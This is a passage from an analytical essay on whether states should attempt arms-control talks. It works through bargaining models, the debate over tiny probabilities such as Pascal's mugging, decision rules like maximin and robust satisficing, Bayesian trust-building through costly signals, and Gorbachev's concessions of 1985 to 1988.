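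Without talks, armed states demand 0.64 of the prize and unarmed states demand 0.36. An armed state and an unarmed one therefore settle, two unarmed states split the prize equally, and two armed states go to war. Half of all states arm. An armed state then gets 0.52 on average, or 0.43 after paying for its weapons. An unarmed state also gets 0.43, so neither has a reason to change. War breaks out in the quarter of disputes where both sides are armed.

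If the two states meet after deciding whether to arm but before making their demands, they can tell each other whether they are armed. Two armed states will then sometimes agree to split the prize and avoid a war. They can't agree every time, because an unarmed state could then claim to be armed without any risk. If they agreed in one case out of ten and half of all states still armed, war would break out in 22.5 percent of disputes instead of 25 percent.

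But meeting an armed rival is now worth 0.41 to an armed state instead of 0.4, so arming has become the better choice and more states do it. The share rises until arming and not arming are equally good again. That happens when an armed state runs the same risk of war as it did before there were talks:

Share of states that arm × share of armed pairs that fight = 0.5

If nine armed pairs in ten fight, the share of states that arm must be 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56 percent. A war needs two armed states, so the share of disputes that end in war is 0.5 × 56 percent, or about 28 percent. The talks prevent some wars between armed states and create enough additional armed states to more than make up for it. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that this happens with any talks that reliably make peace more likely at a given level of arming, as long as arming is neither too cheap nor too expensive. (In this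 example, the cost has to be between about 0.08 and 0.10.)

A mediator can reverse the result without any money, troops or information of her own. She asks each side in private whether it is armed and then makes a proposal. With these numbers, if only one side is armed, she usually proposes 0.64 and 0.36, but about 9 percent of the time she proposes an equal split. If both are armed, she proposes an equal split about 16 percent of the time and otherwise walks out, and they fight. An armed state that is offered an equal split therefore can't tell whether its rival is armed too. The chance that it is armed is 58 percent, which makes fighting worth exactly 0.5 on average, so the state does no worse by accepting.

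This helps unarmed states, which now sometimes get half the prize from an armed rival. Armed states do no better than they would by fighting, so fewer states arm.

| | States that arm | Disputes that end in war | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 0.430 |
| Talks without a mediator | 56% | 28% | 0.422 |
| Talks with a mediator | 44% | 17% | 0.443 |

The mediator has to be willing to walk out on 84 percent of the pairs of armed states she meets, knowing that war will follow. If she always stayed, unarmed states would pretend to be armed. Meirowitz and colleagues interviewed an experienced mediator from the Council of Europe, who confirmed that a credible threat to quit matters a great deal. The result still holds if she has a small chance of staying when she should leave, but not if the chance is large.

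Several other assumptions matter more for deciding whether to seek an arms agreement. States in the model arm in secret, so their weapons can't deter anybody. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections or spying would increase or reduce arming. The states also negotiate after they have armed, and they negotiate over the prize, not the weapons. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, states talk before deciding whether to arm, and talking makes them arm less. The two results don't conflict, because they describe different kinds of talks. An offer to limit weapons that nobody has built yet is closer to Baliga and Sjöström's model, while a standing promise to negotiate over any future crisis is closer to that of Meirowitz and colleagues. Their result carries over to arms control most naturally through bargaining chips, because a state that expects it can trade its weapons for something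 later has less to lose by building them.

### How little hidden cost is needed

In the worked example that introduced the formula, C, the cost of trying, was set at 1, and trying was worth +0.8. If the true cost is 2, trying is worth −0.2, and the break-even probability rises from 5.2 to 6.2 percent, just above the 6 percent chance of success. A working agreement is worth 100 in that example, so overlooking a cost equal to 1 percent of its value is enough to reverse the decision.

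It makes little difference whether the state bears the extra loss every time it tries or only when it fails, because it fails 94 percent of the time. A loss of 0.86 from each failure is enough to make trying no longer worthwhile. Trying also stops being worthwhile if exploiters sign 36 percent of the time instead of 30, or if the loss from undetected cheating is 48 instead of 40.

Higher stakes would widen these margins where the hidden loss is a leader's prestige or diplomats' time, because neither loss grows with the size of the catastrophe. They wouldn't do so where talks delay a weapon that would have deterred a war. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest when they can name a particular programme that talks would delay and explain what the rival could do in the meantime.

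### The costs of refusing

Not trying has downsides too, and they are just as easy to leave out. Weisiger lists the harms of having no agreement, mainly spending on weapons and the risk of a crisis or war that limits might have prevented. V already includes these harms, because it is the value of an agreement compared with carrying on as before, so adding them separately would count them twice. But the formula leaves out the effect of the refusal itself.

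A government that refuses an offer to negotiate can be blamed for it, even if the offer was insincere. In late October 1948, during the first Arab-Israeli war, Israel helped to draft a Security Council resolution that told both sides to return to earlier lines and negotiate. Israel was winning and expected the Arab states to refuse. They did, and according to *Words of War* they took the international criticism while Israel carried on fighting in the Negev. The New Paradigms Forum's *International Negotiations* says that a government that does talk can show its own public and other countries that it "went the extra mile" before doing anything else.

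A refusal can also frighten the rival. An exploiter has little use for an agreement that would really bind it, so a conditional cooperator whose offer gets no answer may conclude that it faces an exploiter and arm itself. Governments can also lose the habit of negotiating. In a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Brewer thinks the United States already underuses negotiation because its political culture has at times treated talking to adversaries as weakness and looked down on the resulting deals.

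The sceptics' proposals should be judged by the same standard. Dodge wants the United States to make substantially more than the planned 80 plutonium cores for warheads each year, and to be able to test a nuclear weapon within two years. These measures might deter an exploiter, but they might also alarm a conditional cooperator, and they take money and attention from other things. A critic who counts the hidden harms of talks but assumes that a build-up has none makes the mistake that the institute attributes to arms controllers.

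In the worked example, with C raised to 2, a refusal that does 0.3 of harm is enough to make trying the better choice again. A government can change these harms more easily than it can measure them, and some of the institute's advice would help it do so. Trachtenberg accepts regular discussions with Russia and China as long as they don't turn into negotiations. Dodge wants a team of critics to advise every American delegation, and a rule against treating a signature as success in itself. A state that followed this advice, kept its programmes going during talks and said little in public would avoid much of what the sceptics warn about. But it would also have less to offer, because a rival that saw no restraint during the talks would have little reason to expect any afterwards.

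## How to choose when the odds are tiny or unknown

Most of the disagreement so far has been about which numbers to put in the expected-value formula. Some people would object to using the formula at all, either because it can justify pursuing a tiny chance of an enormous benefit or because nobody knows the probabilities.

### A mugger without a gun

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the mugger would keep a promise, so the mugger offers to return 2,000 times the wallet's contents the next day. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the man has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in 10 quadrillion,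 which gives the offer an expected value of 100 happy days. He hands over the wallet because it is worth only one happy day to him.

Pascal had a good reason for refusing the earlier offer, since promises often become less believable as they grow. But that reason protects him only if the probability falls at least as fast as the reward rises, and a mugger who can name any number will try to name a reward large enough to outweigh its improbability.

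Mathematicians have known of a similar problem since 1713. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each extra flip. Half of all games pay only $2, yet the expected value is infinite, because each possible game length adds $1 to the sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Cramér proposed in 1728 that a sensible man would get no more use from twenty million coins than from ten million. If value has a ceiling like this, the mugger eventually can't improve his offer by promising more, but a ceiling is harder to accept when the prize is other people's lives.

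In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes keeping the values of outcomes unchanged but treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Under this rule, Pascal would not hand over his wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

### Why every way out has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that the simplest version of Monton's proposal fails when every outcome is unlikely. Any course of events is improbable if we describe it in enough detail, so we might ignore all of them. They suggest a repair they call tail discounting, which ignores only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties.

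Their main result applies to the repaired version too. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9 percent, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the man has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of living any longer, and he dies that night.

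Beckstead and Thomas call taking every swap reckless, because it means giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something big enough. Refusing a swap is timid, because it means turning down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning. Anyone who ignores chances below one in a thousand has to refuse at around the 6,900th swap, even though it is as good a bargain as the one before it. The remaining option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the final ticket is not better than the original. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

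The proof starts with a sure thing and assumes we are never timid, so some larger prize always makes up for a slight fall in probability. Enough slight falls will bring the probability as low as anyone likes. By transitivity, the last gamble is then better than the sure thing, so we are reckless.

Timidity has odd results, though it may sound like common sense. Suppose a raffle has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might think this at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of lives. Now change the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives 99 times in 100 and 999 lives the other time. That is surely an improvement, and so is changing the figures again to 100,000 and 998. After a thousand such improvements, the prize saves nobody in the unlucky case and an astronomical number otherwise. This is the 9.9 percent gamble that the timid person did not prefer.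 Cibinel (2023) finds a similar problem in any precise method of ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting. Any such method either leads back to reckless choices or produces circular preferences.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He asks whether to spend $2,000 on saving one person from malaria or on research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even at odds of one in 10<sup>100</sup>. Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match is one in 100 as when it is one in a million. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism must accept that which gamble is better can depend on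 events they can't affect, even events in ancient Egypt.

The evidence from jurors is weaker than it looks. If people can't feel the difference between one in 100 and one in a million, they will also struggle to estimate the probabilities that the calculation requires. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* defends a middle position, that a person may have no settled preference between the safe option and the long shot. This is a respectable philosophical position, but a government can't use it to decide how to answer an invitation to talks.

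### Is a treaty a long shot of this kind?

The 6 percent chance of a working agreement in the worked example is far larger than one in 10 quadrillion. The chance that an attempt prevents a catastrophe is smaller, one in 2,000 in the earlier illustration, because an agreement only reduces the danger. But regulators put a monetary value on risks of one in 10,000, and this isn't considered a case of Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares some low-probability causes to voting in an election, where one person's effect is also tiny but most people still see a reason to take part.

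A government that counts only its present citizens also can't be reckless in the full sense, because the number of lives it could save is limited. At $14.2 million a life, 335 million Americans are worth about $4.8 quadrillion, so expected value favours a $10 billion attempt only if it has at least a 1 in 480,000 chance, approximately, of saving them all. The puzzles about unlimited prizes matter mainly to those who add an unlimited number of future lives.

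A single meeting is a harder case. If a campaign of 600 meetings has a 6 percent chance of producing an agreement, and each meeting contributes equally, one meeting adds about one chance in 10,000. A government that ignored any chance below one in 1,000 would see no reason to hold any particular meeting, even though it would see good reason to hold all 600. Its conclusion would depend on how it divided up the world, which Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, regards as an unavoidable drawback of ignoring small probabilities. The sensible response is to assess the campaign as a whole, though someone still has to decide where it begins and ends.

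Barrington adds that people who ignore improbable outcomes become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A sceptic who dismisses talks because they have only a one-in-2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe must also dismiss a one-in-2,000 chance that delaying a weapon will cause one.

Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider the whole series of decisions they face, all but the most risk-averse would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. Gains and losses tend to even out over many bets. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 6 percent chance of success, have a 71 percent chance of producing at least one success.

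But attempts with the same rival are not independent. In the worked example, the rival has a 70 percent chance of being an exploiter. If it is one and never changes, all twenty attempts fail, so the chance of at least one success is only about 30 percent. A war could also end the series early. Zhao's argument works better for a foreign ministry with many small negotiations than for a state with one dangerous rival.

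### Risk and uncertainty

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for ignoring tiny chances: the evidence is usually too coarse to give them definite values. Nobody can tell whether one meeting raises the chance of an agreement by one in 10,000 or lowers it by the same amount. But the same may be true of larger probabilities, including the chance that the rival is a conditional cooperator.

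Nelson's main objection to the usual way of thinking about arms talks, in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2018), is that negotiators mostly face uncertainty rather than risk. She uses the old distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they aren't. Negotiators rely on intelligence estimates of the rival's weapons and intentions that they can't have much confidence in. They may suspect that the other side has come to extract information or to lock in an advantage, as both sides did in the first strategic arms talks. They can't always tell what a concession is worth, and talks on missiles in Europe stalled over how many Soviet SS-20s equalled one American Pershing. Governments also change, as Reagan remarked at Reykjavik when he refused to limit his missile defence programme.

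People dislike unknown odds. The economist Daniel Ellsberg observed that most would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, though they have no reason to think red is less likely in the second urn. Nelson adds that when every option is ambiguous, people tend to put off choosing. A government that puts off choosing whether to attempt arms talks is not attempting them, even if it never decided against them.

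A defender of expected value can reply that a government has to act on some estimate. In the worked example, trying is worth 26q − 7, where q is the probability that the rival is a conditional cooperator. If all that is known is that q lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the value of trying could be anywhere from −4.4 to +6. Using the midpoint, 0.3, gives +0.8 again. A government can act on that figure, but good evidence that q is 0.3 would give the same one. Other rules try to avoid using the midpoint.

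### Three rules and one table

We can redraw the worked example to show what happens in each possible future. Suppose an agreement would prevent a war that causes a loss of 100, being cheated causes a loss of 40, and trying causes a loss of 1 whatever the outcome.

| | Talks come to nothing, and there is no war | An agreement would prevent a war | The rival cheats undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try | −1 | −1 | −41 |
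| Don't try | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Estimated chance | 83.5% | 6% | 10.5% |

The first column includes exploiters whose cheating is discovered in time. The expected value is −5.2 for trying and −6 for not trying, so trying is better by 0.8, as before. With the weaker monitoring considered earlier, not trying is better.

The maximin rule is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of trying is −41 and the worst outcome of not trying is −100, so a government that followed maximin would try. It would try even if monitoring were weak or it were almost certain that the rival would cheat, because the rule does not use probabilities.

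Maximin is too extreme to be a general rule. A person who followed it would never cross a road to collect a prize. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases where the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing otherwise. Gardiner takes these conditions from John Rawls and adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic, which excludes threats such as those of a mugger who claims to have magic powers.

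Arms talks meet only some of these conditions. The government has no reliable probabilities, and a war may well be unacceptable. But maximin guarantees only that the government will lose no more than 41, and no government would be nearly indifferent between losing 41 and losing nothing. So even on Gardiner's account, the table doesn't justify using maximin.

In *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, proposes a rule he calls robust satisficing. The planner first decides the worst outcome he could tolerate. He then chooses the option that would still do at least that well under the largest error in his understanding of the situation. The rule seeks an acceptable outcome rather than the best one, and it doesn't focus on the worst case. Ben-Haim applies it to whether to start a war. Peace may look better on the best available estimate, but that estimate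 may depend on a poor understanding of the enemy. Attacking first may have worse results that are easier to predict.

The table has the same shape. If the government's best guess is that talks would come to nothing, not trying is better by 1. But it can also go wrong by 100, whereas trying can go wrong only by 40 more. Which option is more robust depends on what the government can tolerate:

- If it can't tolerate any loss, it shouldn't try. Not trying meets the requirement in two of the three futures and trying meets it in none.
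- If it can tolerate a loss of 50, it should try, because trying never costs that much.
- If it can tolerate a loss of 20, each option fails in one future. The government has to judge whether a preventable war or undetected cheating would be the greater departure from what it expects.

That last judgement looks very much like a judgement of probability. Ben-Haim's method doesn't require exact numbers, but people using it must still sometimes judge which surprise is more remote.

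The rules disagree as follows:

| Rule | Starting odds | Weaker monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Try | Don't try |
| Maximin | Try | Try |
| Robust satisficing, 50 tolerable | Try | Try |
| Robust satisficing, no loss tolerable | Don't try | Don't try |

Robust satisficing can be used to justify starting a war, so it isn't cautious in the everyday sense. Ben-Haim shows that two states could each believe peace was the better option and still go to war, because each found attacking more robust. He argues that Israel could have justified its attack in June 1967 this way, though he doesn't claim that its leaders reasoned like that. A government that adopts the method to justify talks should expect its generals to use it to argue for attacking.

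### A catastrophe on either side

Advocates of talks often appeal to precaution, arguing that nobody should gamble with a nuclear war. The table's figures support this argument only because they treat being cheated as less bad than war. If an undetected lead would let the rival dictate terms or strike without fear of reply, the loss from being cheated might be 120. The worst outcome of trying would then be −121, and maximin would favour not trying. Either set of figures could be reasonable.

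Maximin's recommendation can also reverse for a much sillier reason. Suppose there is another possible future in which war comes whatever anyone does. The government would lose 100 in that future if it hadn't sought an agreement, and 101 if it had, because the talks would have wasted 1. Under maximin, that difference of 1 is enough to rule out trying. Robust satisficing handles this case better. If a loss of 50 is tolerable and being cheated again means a loss of 40, trying leads to an intolerable loss only in the future where war is unavoidable. Not trying leads to one there too, and also in the future where an agreement would have prevented the war.

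An advocate of talks who rejects expected value in favour of precaution therefore has to explain why the war that talks might prevent should count but a decisive lead for the rival should not. An opponent who appeals to precaution has to defend counting the rival's lead but not the war. An opponent who dismisses talks because success is too unlikely has to state the probability below which he ignores an outcome, then apply the same threshold to the harms he expects from talks. A planner who prefers robust satisficing has to say openly how much loss the country can tolerate, though few governments would want to put that in writing.

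## Whether an offer can reveal a rival's intentions

In the worked example, trying is worth 26q − 7, where q is the chance that the rival is a conditional cooperator. A government that knew more about q would often decide better, and it might learn something about q from the rival's answer to an offer. Even an offer that fails could therefore be worth making. But the government can learn from the answer only if conditional cooperators and exploiters tend to answer differently, and some of the earliest research on the question gave reasons to doubt that they would.

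### Offers that a deceiver would also accept

In *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, a memorandum for the US Air Force, Averch (1963) compared two possible Soviet Unions. One wanted stable deterrence, in which neither superpower would ever prefer to strike first. The other wanted superiority and had to hide that aim until it was ready. Averch assumed that the Soviet Union was behind, with vulnerable missiles that were slow to fire, so it would have to replace them whichever aim it had.

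A sincere Soviet Union and a deceptive one would both agree to scrap old missiles under inspection. The sincere one would do it to show good faith, and the deceptive one would do it to lull American suspicions while giving up weapons it no longer needed. A deceiver could also accept a ban on building more of the current missiles if it was counting on the next generation. A refusal would be hard to interpret too, because even poor missiles help a weaker state deter an attack, so a sincere Soviet Union might be more reluctant to give them up than a deceiver would.

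Building civil defence shelters would be just as ambiguous. A sincere Soviet Union might build them because it feared an American attack, while a deceptive one would need them to survive retaliation for its own attack. If the deceptive Soviet Union could build shelters quickly, it could sign a ban on them, comply under full inspection, and withdraw when its new missiles were ready.

Averch wanted officials to design their offers to draw out information about the other side. He suggested making a series of proposals that they expected it to reject, because the pattern of rejections might reveal its intentions. For example, if a state accepts every limit on its old missiles but refuses every limit on its next ones, that suggests it wants to keep developing new missiles.

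The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency began paying for more mathematical work in 1964. It hired game theorists, including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, through a Princeton consulting firm. In Hart (2006), *An interview with Robert Aumann*, Aumann recalls noticing with his colleagues that the Geneva disarmament talks were repeated and that neither side knew how many weapons the other had. Any US proposal might reveal what weapons the United States had and so affect later rounds. According to the publisher's summary of the book by Aumann and his colleagues, neither side even knew what a given agreement would be worth to itself.

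They studied repeated games in which at least one player knows something the other does not. Suppose a thief knows which of two locked warehouses is full, and the owner refills it every day. A guard who can't see inside watches one of them each night and learns in the morning where the thief went. If there were only one night, the thief would go to the full warehouse and have an even chance of finding it unguarded. But if he keeps going there, the guard works out which one is full and the thief gets nothing more. Over many nights, the thief does best by choosing at random, as though he knew nothing, and he succeeds one night in four.

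Aumann says in Hart that in the long run you can use information only to the extent that you are willing to reveal it. An exploiter's secret is its intention, so it can't keep taking advantage of a rival's trust without revealing that intention. This suggests that repeated dealings can show what a rival intends, but it assumes that no single dealing is worth more than all the others together. It may not hold for the deceiver in Averch, which has to use its secret only once.

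The theorists also considered games in which both players can gain. According to Sorin's review of the book, they found that in some situations cooperation would be better for both players but can't occur in equilibrium, because of incomplete information, mistrust and the possibility of cheating.

### How sure a state has to be

A state can show restraint without being certain of its rival's intentions. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models how states reassure each other, with trust as the q in the expected-value formula.

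With the stag-hunt payoffs from the start, restraint pays only if the rival is at least two thirds likely to hold back too. If conditional cooperators will hold back and exploiters will arm, q itself has to be at least two thirds, and that is the trust threshold. For other payoffs, it is

Threshold = loss from restraint if the rival arms ÷ (that loss + gain from restraint if the rival holds back)

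Here the loss is 2 (getting 0 instead of 2) and the gain is 1 (getting 4 instead of 3), so the threshold is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 2/3. If being the only one to hold back were worth −2 instead of 0, the loss would be 4 and the threshold would be 4/5.

The threshold is a minimum, because a conditional cooperator will show restraint only if it trusts the other side enough. Each side therefore has to reassure the other.

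### Learning from a returned offer

Suppose a government starts with q at 0.5, which is too low for restraint. It makes a small offer, such as closing one minor base, and waits to see whether the rival does something similar. Suppose also that 90 percent of conditional cooperators would reciprocate, and that 50 percent of exploiters would too, to keep up appearances.

The table shows how many of 100 possible rivals, 50 of each type, would still fit what the government has seen.

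| | Conditional cooperators | Exploiters | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any offer | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| One offer returned | 45 | 25 | 0.64 |
| Two offers returned | 40.5 | 12.5 | 0.76 |

After one returned offer, 45 of the 70 remaining rivals are conditional cooperators, a share of 0.64, just short of the two thirds required. A second returned offer raises the share to 0.76, which is enough.

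This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. A conditional cooperator is 1.8 times as likely as the other type of rival to return an offer (90 ÷ 50), so each returned offer multiplies the odds that the rival is a conditional cooperator by 1.8. If the odds start at 1 to 1, the first returned offer raises them to 1.8 to 1 and the second to 3.24 to 1, which passes the threshold of 2 to 1. A government that started with a probability of 0.3, as in the worked example, would need three returned offers.

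A refusal would be stronger evidence, since only 10 percent of conditional cooperators refuse, while half of exploiters do. One refusal cuts trust from 0.5 to 0.17, and it would then take four returned offers in a row to reach the threshold.

The calculation assumes that the rival answers each offer independently. But an exploiter that reciprocated the first offer to deceive would probably reciprocate the second for the same reason. If the same half of exploiters reciprocated every offer, while each conditional cooperator still had a 10 percent chance of refusing each time, trust would be 0.62 after two reciprocated offers, slightly lower than after one. In that case, repeating a small offer is useless, and the government has to ask for something that a deceiver would be reluctant to give.

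### How much a signal has to cost

A costly signal is an act that would hurt an exploiter more than it would hurt a conditional cooperator. In Kydd's model, the two states meet twice, first facing a version of the main choice with different stakes. The parameter α is the importance of the first choice relative to the second, so if α is 0.5, everything in the first round is worth half as much as in the second.

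The aim is for conditional cooperators to hold back from arming in the first round and for exploiters to arm, so that each side learns which type its rival is. In the main round, conditional cooperators then hold back only if their rival held back in the first.

Take a conditional cooperator first. With the report's payoffs, holding back in the first round costs it α(2 − 3q) on average compared with arming. If the rival turns out to be another conditional cooperator, the two then get 4 each in the main round instead of 2, which adds 2q on average. The risk is worth taking if

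α ≤ 2q ÷ (2 − 3q)

An exploiter gives up more by holding back, α(2 − q), because it forgoes the chance to exploit its rival at once. In return, it can exploit a trusting rival in the main round and get 5 instead of 2, which adds 3q. It will prefer to arm immediately if

α ≥ 3q ÷ (2 − q)

When q is 0.5, α must be between 1 and 2, so the first step must matter at least as much as the choice it prepares for. When q is 0.3, α must be between 0.53 and 0.55, and no government could judge a concession that precisely. When q is below about 0.29, no first step is suitable.

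Kydd is more optimistic, concluding that two states that both want security can always find signals that will reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at first. The difference comes from the payoffs. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents a version of his model in which an exploiter gains exactly as much from exploiting its rival as a conditional cooperator gains from mutual restraint. In the payoffs used here, the exploiter gains 50% more than the conditional cooperator.

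| Trust at the start | Suitable α, equal gains | Suitable α, exploiter gains half as much again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 or more | 1 to 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 to 1.5 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.25 | None |

Kydd writes that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This condition seems likely to hold for many rivals, but perhaps not for one that expects a decisive advantage from cheating. Even with equal gains, the range of offers that can reassure gets very narrow when trust is low.

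Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. A computer paired them at random, gave each player either stag-hunt or prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, and told them the chance that their partner was a conditional cooperator (a third, a half or two thirds). The players then played a first round, with α from 0.2 to 2, followed by the main round for up to a dollar.

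The players responded to costly signals as Kydd predicted. When the stakes, measured by α, were set at 0.2, less than 60 percent of those who cooperated in the first round were conditional cooperators. When α was 2, the share was nearly 85 percent, but far fewer players cooperated in that round. Pairs of conditional cooperators did best at intermediate stakes.

Even so, they did much worse than the model predicts. With trust at two thirds and the best stakes, all such pairs should have cooperated in the main round, but only 54 percent did. With trust at one third, 60 to 80 percent failed even at intermediate stakes. Players who armed when they should have cooperated guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. The players were students risking a dollar and may not behave like foreign ministers, but their problem was much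 easier because they knew the payoffs and the starting odds exactly.

### Graduated reciprocation

Small offers teach little and large ones are dangerous, so one solution is to start small and increase the stakes. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), under the name of graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a series of small conciliatory steps and carries out each one on schedule, whether or not the rival has responded. It invites the rival to do something in return but doesn't say exactly what. It keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout, and takes larger steps only if the rival answers the smaller ones. (Kennedy's speech of June 1963 is the usual example.)

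Osgood's early steps can be small because they don't have to prove the rival's intentions. If the rival reciprocates, trust grows, and the state can risk a larger step that a deceiver would be less willing to match.

In the example, a refusal cut trust to 0.17 on the assumption that nine in ten conditional cooperators would return an offer. Fewer might do so if they are frightened and suspect a trick. If only 60 percent would return the first offer, a refusal lowers trust from 0.5 to just 0.44, and it makes sense to try again. If the rival still refuses after several steps have been carried out as promised, suspicion is a less convincing excuse.

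The weakness of Osgood's plan is that a patient exploiter can reciprocate too. The steps would expose it only when they required it to give up something it wanted to keep.

### When a failed first step was still worth taking

The value of information is the gain in expected value from learning something before making a choice. In the worked example, q is 0.3 and a full attempt is worth 0.8. Suppose the government makes a small offer first, then a full attempt only if the rival reciprocates. The response rates are again 90 and 50 percent.

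The rival returns the offer 62 percent of the time. This raises q to 0.44 and the value of a full attempt to 4.3. The other 38 percent of the time, q falls to 0.08, and a full attempt would be worth −4.95, so the government stops. Without the offer it would have gone ahead in those cases too. The offer is therefore worth

0.38 × 4.95 = 1.88

All of this value comes from the cases where the offer fails. If the offer costs 1 and the rival refuses it, the government is 1 worse off than if it had done nothing, and critics will call the money wasted. But the government is nearly 4 better off than if it had gone straight to the full attempt.

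With the weaker monitoring considered earlier, a full attempt is worth −1.72, so a government that has to decide at once should not make one. If it makes the small offer first, the plan is worth 1.42 before subtracting the cost of the offer, so the offer can be worth making even when an immediate full attempt is not.

Information has no value if it can't change the decision. In the restraint example, where trust started at 0.5, a single offer would have been worthless by itself, because trust would have stayed below two thirds whatever the rival did. Information is also worthless to a government that has already decided whether to negotiate.

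Averch's deceiver can also make the offer useless. In the worked example, 30 percent of exploiters would sign an agreement and cheat. If these are all among the 50 percent that reciprocate the small offer, a full attempt is worth 0.9 when the rival reciprocates and 0.6 when it refuses, since any exploiter that refuses the offer would not have signed the agreement either. The government should make the full attempt in both cases, so whatever it gave up to make the offer did not help it decide.

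*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, gives a related reason to avoid committing too early. It considers whether to develop wild land whose future value is uncertain. Because the owner can build later but can't restore the wilderness, waiting lets him use whatever he learns in the meantime. Even an owner who doesn't mind risk should therefore be more reluctant to build than average estimates of the costs and benefits suggest. Economists call this value of keeping a choice open quasi-option value.

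For a state unsure of its rival, this favours pausing a weapons programme over dismantling it, and delaying a deployment that would be hard to undo. But the landowner learns by waiting, while a government may have to make an offer to learn anything about its rival. A first step that is safer for the state because it is easy to reverse also usually reveals less about the state's own intentions, since a deceiver could take and reverse the same step.

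### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985 to 1988

The best-known test case for these ideas is how Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded the United States that the Soviet Union had changed. In 1985 he suspended nuclear tests, and kept extending the pause into early 1987 even though the United States kept testing. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. In December 1987 he signed the INF Treaty, which required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. He began withdrawing from Afghanistan in May 1988, and that December he announced a cut of half a million troops.

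Kydd returned to the case in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), where he called the INF Treaty the first important costly signal. On his reading, the early gestures changed few minds because a state that meant to exploit the other side could have made them too. The Soviet Union could resume testing whenever it liked, and its proposal to abolish nuclear weapons required no sacrifice unless others accepted it. In its later concessions, it gave up things that an expansionist government would have wanted to keep. Savranskaya and Blanton support part of this reading in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, where they call the treaty a "hugely unequal agreement" for the Soviet side.

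The order of events broadly fits. Ronald Reagan said in Red Square in May 1988 that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another time. Sceptics were also understandably slow to be persuaded. A sceptic might have thought in 1985 that there was a 10 percent chance that the Soviet Union wanted mutual restraint. Seeing a signal that a conditional cooperator was six times as likely to send as an exploiter should have raised that chance only to 40 percent. A second signal of the same strength would have raised it to 80 percent.

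But much of the change in American opinion came before the treaty or had little to do with weapons. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, which impressed some of his harshest critics in Washington. He also loosened controls on emigration and the press. Jack Matlock, then Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union, thought the Soviet foreign minister's new attitude to human rights probably did more than anything else to convince Secretary of State George Shultz that the two governments had compatible goals.

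Reforms at home have an advantage as signals, because a rival can do little to exploit them. Freeing a dissident doesn't leave a country open to attack, so a frightened government can do it without trusting its rival. But it is hard to infer a government's foreign policy intentions from such reforms. A government that planned to resume the contest later might also reform its economy first, and some American officials suspected the Soviet Union of doing this. The CIA's senior analyst of the Soviet Union later recalled that sceptics could still make this argument until Gorbachev's political changes of late 1988.

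The Soviet economy was struggling and the arms race was expensive, which also complicates Kydd's reading. If an exploiter in the same position would also have had to cut back, the concessions were weaker evidence of Soviet intentions than they looked. *Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty* adds that Gorbachev accepted inspections because he had started to trust the United States, partly through his advisers and partly because he had come to understand how mutual fear feeds an arms race. So the treaty may have revealed that the Soviet Union was a conditional cooperator that had lost its fear, and an earlier refusal would not have proved that it was an exploiter.

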